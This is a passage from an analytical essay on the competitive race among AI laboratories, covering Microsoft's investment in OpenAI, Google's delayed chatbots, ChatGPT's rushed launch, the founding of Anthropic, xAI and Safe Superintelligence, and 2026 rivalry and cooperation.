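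The best evidence against this argument comes from Chinese companies, some of which say they are trying to build AGI. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, named AGI as its main objective. In September he went further and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also said his company was trying to build AGI.

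Wu and Liang speak for their companies, but the claim at issue is mostly about the Chinese state. American laboratories had been aiming at AGI for years before the US government showed much interest, so a Chinese company's ambitions don't show that China has a national programme. But Beijing has more influence over its companies than Washington has over American ones, and it could adopt their goal quickly, so the "yet" in Rendall and colleagues' judgement is important.

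Rendall and colleagues think that the United States might provoke the race it fears. AI systems are harder to count than missiles, so each government could overestimate the other's progress or its own chances in a war. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and an AI race would make a crisis there more dangerous. They doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival just to stop its AI research. But they think the risk would grow if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves, because the other side might expect to lose its security permanently. A country that won the race could also lose control of the AI it had built.

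American developers may still be sincere about racing China, since a developer can hurry because of a rival that isn't really trying. Altman's reported warning about a Chinese Manhattan Project may have been wrong in 2017, but officials who believed it would have had as much reason to hurry as if it were true.

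## 2019 to 2026: commercial competition and new laboratories

Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's growth after 2019, and it had its own reasons to fear Google. On 12 June 2019, three months after OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and Gates about OpenAI. The exchange is public as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). Scott admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing to build game-playing systems, but he took them more seriously once they applied the same machines and software to language. He "got very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's.

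His main example was BERT, a language model that Google published in October 2018. Microsoft took about six months to train its own copy of the largest version, even with Google's design to follow, because its computing systems weren't good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so Scott reckoned it had gained a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones. Google had just risen 10 percentage points on one measure Microsoft used to compare how search engines answer questions, and Scott wrote that Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily good".

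Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief, Amy Hood, the same day, saying it explained why he wanted "to do this". Forty days later, on 22 July, Microsoft announced that it was investing $1 billion in OpenAI.

Google's improvements had made Scott worry about search and email, where Microsoft had its own products to defend. This was an ordinary commercial concern. OpenAI's founders had feared Google for a different reason, but Microsoft could be a useful ally without sharing it.

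Black bars cover most of the four-page email, so Scott may also have discussed AGI or its dangers. The messages came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's OpenAI partnership was born from Google envy*. The exhibit number begins with "DX", the usual mark for a defendant's exhibit, so Google probably submitted the email. Google would have wanted to show the judge that Microsoft had fallen behind through its own weakness.

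Nadella's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, on 11 May 2026, also supports this. According to GeekWire, he called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. It had to take scarce computing away from its own AI teams. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out, Microsoft was already planning its largest investment in OpenAI, another $10 billion. Nadella was worried about his partner as well as about Google. He wrote that month that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the better business.

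Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). A memo to Microsoft's board in January 2023 projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the total investment, and a footnote provided for that figure to grow by 20% a year from 2025. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero. A new agreement in 2025 removed the caps on Microsoft's returns.

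Competition with Google also affected who would oversee OpenAI. Redmondmag (2026) reported from the trial that when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Nadella worried that Altman or his team might join a rival such as Google. During the talks that brought Altman back a few days later, Altman and other insiders asked Nadella about possible new directors. He objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. The board could have ignored him, but OpenAI's largest investor was now commenting on candidates for a board that was supposed to protect the company's mission from its investors.

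### The chatbots Google didn't release

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. Its researchers described Meena in January 2020. The company demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 and let a small number of people try it, under tight restrictions, in August 2022. By then two of the engineers behind these systems, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left to start a chatbot company, Character.AI, because they were frustrated that Google wouldn't release their work.

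Google's executives said they were protecting the company's reputation. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up. People relied on Google for correct answers, and chatbots often made things up. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have reduced Google's revenue from advertising beside search results. Caution and self-interest were both reasons to wait, so it is difficult to tell them apart.

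Either way, Google didn't behave as Altman and Musk had expected in 2015. It was quick to use language models where they improved its existing products, as Scott had noticed, but slow to release a new kind of product that might embarrass it. That slowness is weak evidence of how Google would have behaved close to AGI, when the stakes would have been much higher.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, apparently in a hurry. Two weeks earlier, it had heard that Anthropic, the company its former staff had founded, was working on a chatbot. Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product, according to four people who spoke to Reuters (ARY News, *OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

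The four sources are anonymous, and they spoke while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Some of them may have wanted to make Altman look rash or Anthropic look important. But their story is probably true, because The New York Times published a similar account in February 2023, about two months after the launch. It reported that staff had been given thirteen days' notice and that OpenAI's leaders feared a rival would release a chatbot first.

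If so, ChatGPT is one of the best examples of racing in the two laboratories' history, because OpenAI moved faster in response to a particular rival, though that rival was not DeepMind. The order seems to have changed the release date more than the product, since OpenAI already had the underlying model and had been working on a chat version. Nobody has shown which tests, if any, OpenAI skipped to be ready in time.

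Anthropic hadn't released anything. It wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research. Its restraint didn't slow OpenAI down, because OpenAI reacted to a rumour about what Anthropic might do next. Any laboratory that hopes to stay at the frontier without speeding up its rivals faces this problem, because they will respond to what they think it can do, whether or not it releases a product.

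### How Google responded

| Event | Date | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times reports a "code red" at Google | 21 December 2022 | 21 |
| Microsoft announces its third investment in OpenAI | 23 January 2023 | 54 |
| Google announces its chatbot, Bard | 6 February | 68 |
| Microsoft adds a chatbot to its search engine, Bing | 7 February | 69 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Anthropic releases Claude | 14 March | 104 |
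| Google opens Bard to the public | 21 March | 111 |
| Google announces the merger of Brain and DeepMind | 20 April | 141 |
| Google DeepMind releases Gemini | 6 December | 371 |

Google kept its chatbots back for more than three years after describing Meena, then released Bard within four months of ChatGPT. The risks it had worried about remained. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still released Bard six weeks later. Cheaper chips or a new published method can't explain such a sudden change. Nadella openly wanted this reaction, telling The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

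The merger put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory, with Dean as chief scientist. Hassabis now had all of Google's main AI researchers under him, the closest DeepMind had come to the singleton plan, but he had to use them to catch up with a competitor's product. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026) summarises Kevin Roose's 2026 book on the laboratories' leaders, which portrays Hassabis as a scientist forced into a race he didn't want. He had imagined a laboratory run by scientists and world leaders that would show AI to the public only after solving the big problems.

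### Did distrust keep producing laboratories?

OpenAI's founders had distrusted Hassabis. Later, the distrust was directed mostly at Altman, and three of OpenAI's most important early figures started competitors.

Dario Amodei led much of the research behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. He left OpenAI at the end of that year with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. He told Fortune in 2023 that the group had believed models would keep improving with more compute, but that making them safe would require something besides scale. According to VandeHei's summary, Amodei deeply distrusts Altman. Musk also says that Anthropic's founders left because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

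Musk is not a neutral witness about Altman, and both accounts are from 2026. There are no published emails from 2020 comparable to those Altman and Musk exchanged in 2015, so the evidence for distrust is weaker here than for OpenAI. Still, quick profit doesn't explain the founders' departure very well, because they had no product of their own and were leaving the laboratory that had just produced the best language model in the world.

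By 2023 Anthropic also had a commercial argument. TechCrunch reported in April that the company was telling investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A company can believe this and still care about safety, but the belief also gives it a strong reason not to fall behind.

VandeHei says that Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction and then pressed for an American bomb before Germany could build one. The comparison suggests that Amodei thinks he must reach AGI before reckless people do, but it is unclear whether he means China or Altman. This ambiguity is awkward because, if the argument applies to any reckless person, there will always be somebody to race.

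Anthropic's effect on the pace is the easiest of the three to show. It prompted the early release of ChatGPT, and Anthropic and OpenAI have kept responding to each other since. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blamed the split between the two companies for something like a race to build ever more powerful models.

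Musk's stated fears about AI are harder to reconcile with his founding of xAI. He registered the company in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Thirteen days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, which Musk signed, calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He announced xAI in July, saying its purpose was to understand the universe. He thought an AI that cared about truth would be safer because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. But that same week he also said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (McBride and Metz, 2023).

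Musk may have sincerely distrusted Altman and still wanted to win. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported a further reason: Musk thought AI would most likely be good for people, but wanted to be around to see it even if it wasn't. That curiosity is understandable, but it isn't a reason to think that a new laboratory would make anyone safer. xAI probably sped up data-centre construction more than research. In 2024 it said it had built a data centre with 100,000 GPUs in 122 days, far faster than was normal for such projects, and other companies had to decide whether to match it.

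Sutskever founded the third laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They said it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and a business model that would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance the technology as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Sutskever distrusted Altman. He was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023, and he said in a 2025 deposition that he had sent other directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

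A laboratory with nothing to sell should have less reason to hurry than one that reports quarterly results, although its researchers can still hear rumours about rivals and its investors still want it to build advanced AI first. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within three months of its launch. Its co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta, Facebook's parent company, in 2025. The laboratory had released no model by the end of that year, and there is little sign that it changed anyone else's pace, except by competing for researchers and money.

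Distrust explains who founded these laboratories and why they didn't stay where they were, but not how the laboratories grew. In 2015 Altman and Musk had to find donors for a nonprofit. After ChatGPT's release, someone who had fallen out with Altman could raise a billion dollars from investors who may not have cared about the quarrel.

### "Join the club"

In July 2026 Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then had more or less a monopoly on AI. Anthropic had since come out of OpenAI and was now the leader, he said, and this sequence of events had "accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". He added that every option seemed to lead to acceleration, so he could either be sad about it or "join the club".

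This is partly right as history. Without OpenAI, there would have been no Anthropic in 2021 and no ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google would not have needed to respond to either. His account of his own intentions is less convincing. He may not have wanted AI as a whole to speed up, but his 2018 demand for billions of dollars a year shows that he wanted OpenAI to move faster.

Musk's claim that AI development will accelerate whatever anyone does undermines his regret over OpenAI. If the claim is true, OpenAI made little difference and he has nothing to regret. But if OpenAI did make a difference, xAI might too, and he shouldn't have started it so lightly. He could answer that the damage was already done by 2023. That is a reasonable defence of staying in the race, but every company that joins late could use it equally well.

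Musk spoke to The Economist as a competitor. xAI had become part of SpaceX, and ten days before the interview appeared, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the two men trading insults as their companies fought for the lead in AI. Musk's account presents him as the accidental founder of the whole industry and his decision to join it as resignation to the inevitable. That account is also easy to reconcile with his praise for Anthropic. He called Amodei principled and really worried about AI about two months after his company had made a deal with Anthropic, which Thompson covered at the time in *xAI*.

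He also proposed that leading laboratories give each other a week or two to examine new models before release, since "competitors can keep each other honest". According to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he wanted the government to step in only if a company flagged a security problem and wasn't fixing it. Early access would be commercially useful to whichever company was behind, but it would also let each laboratory check how careful the others were being. Askell and colleagues count this among the things that make it easier for a laboratory to be careful itself. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already shared information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they did not share unreleased models, and xAI wasn't a member.

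Musk's admission could still be true. People seldom volunteer that their best-known attempt to help made things worse, and the dates mostly support his account.

### Would there have been a race anyway?

The best reason to think the race would have started without OpenAI is that OpenAI depended on ideas that other companies had already found or soon would have. Google had published the transformer, so any laboratory with enough GPUs could have built on it. Large companies had been bidding against each other for researchers since the 2012 auction of Geoffrey Hinton's company. The worried email that Microsoft's Kevin Scott wrote in 2019 was mostly about Google's progress with BERT, so Microsoft would have had a reason to spend heavily on language models even if OpenAI had never existed.

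Other people could have discovered scaling too. Researchers led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI reported in January 2020 that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers use more compute. The relationship is a power law:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss and C is the compute, with the size of the model chosen well. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. That sounds modest, but it held over many orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could predict roughly what it would get for its money before spending it. A team at Baidu had published similar curves, for several kinds of task including language, in December 2017. Kaplan's group did more with the idea, but the pattern was in the data for anyone who looked.

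If OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months later, another company might well have had the first popular chatbot. Shazeer and De Freitas had opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. In mid-November, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, but withdrew the demonstration after three days because it wrote convincing nonsense.

This argument overlooks the difference between finding an idea and committing a company to it. Baidu published its scaling curves but didn't build GPT-3. Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI used it to build GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. That was more than 500 times the size of the largest version of Google's BERT, which had been announced only 19 months earlier. DeepMind published a larger language model, Gopher, in December 2021, a year and a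 half after GPT-3. VandeHei reports that Hassabis was deeply sceptical of the scaling laws that Altman and Amodei relied on. Without Altman and Amodei, the leading laboratory would have been DeepMind, run by someone who doubted the method and owned by a company reluctant to release the results.

The other chatbots were not entirely independent of OpenAI either. Investors and researchers had seen from GPT-3 in 2020 what a very large model could do, and companies that worked on language models afterwards knew about it. Microsoft might have spent heavily without OpenAI, but Scott estimated that it was years behind Google in scale, and it chose to catch up by paying OpenAI, which already had the ambition to work at that scale.

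Some kind of commercial race over language models therefore looks very likely even without OpenAI, but a 2022 start looks much less certain. Google could have spent several more years using language models to improve its search engine before a serious challenger appeared. Such a delay would have mattered a good deal to anyone who thought safety research was behind, because safety researchers would have had more time, though people who say the race was inevitable sometimes treat the delay as unimportant.

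### The rivals in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were also competing to list their shares first, because the first listing could influence how investors valued the second company. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI followed a week later. OpenAI was hoping for a valuation of around $1 trillion. ARY News reported that executives at each company pressed their bankers for news of the other's plans, and that some banks working for both had to put up barriers between their teams.

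OpenAI and Anthropic also argued about accounting. Anthropic counts everything customers pay as revenue, including the part that goes to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what it keeps after paying Microsoft. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in April that Anthropic's figures were inflated. Anthropic said it was following established rules. By October the companies were also in a price war, according to the Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026), because both needed to show Wall Street that their businesses were sustainable. A price war leaves less money for work that customers don't pay for, though it need not make either company careless.

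In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, a little over three years after the merger, and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. ARY News' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the flagship version of Google's latest Gemini model had missed its planned June launch and that investors worried the company was falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the news. Dean and three other well-known researchers left at the same time to start a company, Discovery Loop.

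Hassabis told staff he was moving because AGI was close, and Pichai said the new role would let him concentrate on shaping its future. Alphabet didn't explain why the changes happened at the same time. A year earlier, some people who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, though his allies there disagreed. Leaders of Google's cloud business welcomed his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom they expected to make Gemini more of a product. Hassabis had sold DeepMind partly to escape commercial pressure, and he may have been pushed aside for commercial reasons. But he may also have been glad to go, because he had never much wanted to run a product business, and he kept his post as head of Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind.

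The companies could still work together. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models, and both had told the US government. They promised to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and to strengthen the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called the joint statement rare. Three days before the statement, both had joined six other companies, including Google and Microsoft, in signing an appeal for a faster move to newer standards.

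Cooperation was unusually easy here. Both companies use the internet, so neither would gain if the internet's encryption failed. Each had found the weaknesses itself, so neither had a secret advantage to give up. By keeping the dates private, they also avoided an argument about who had been first. They didn't promise to slow the training of their next models. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and pointed out that other countries had laboratories too. Altman had reasoned similarly in May 2015, when he first proposed a rival to Google.
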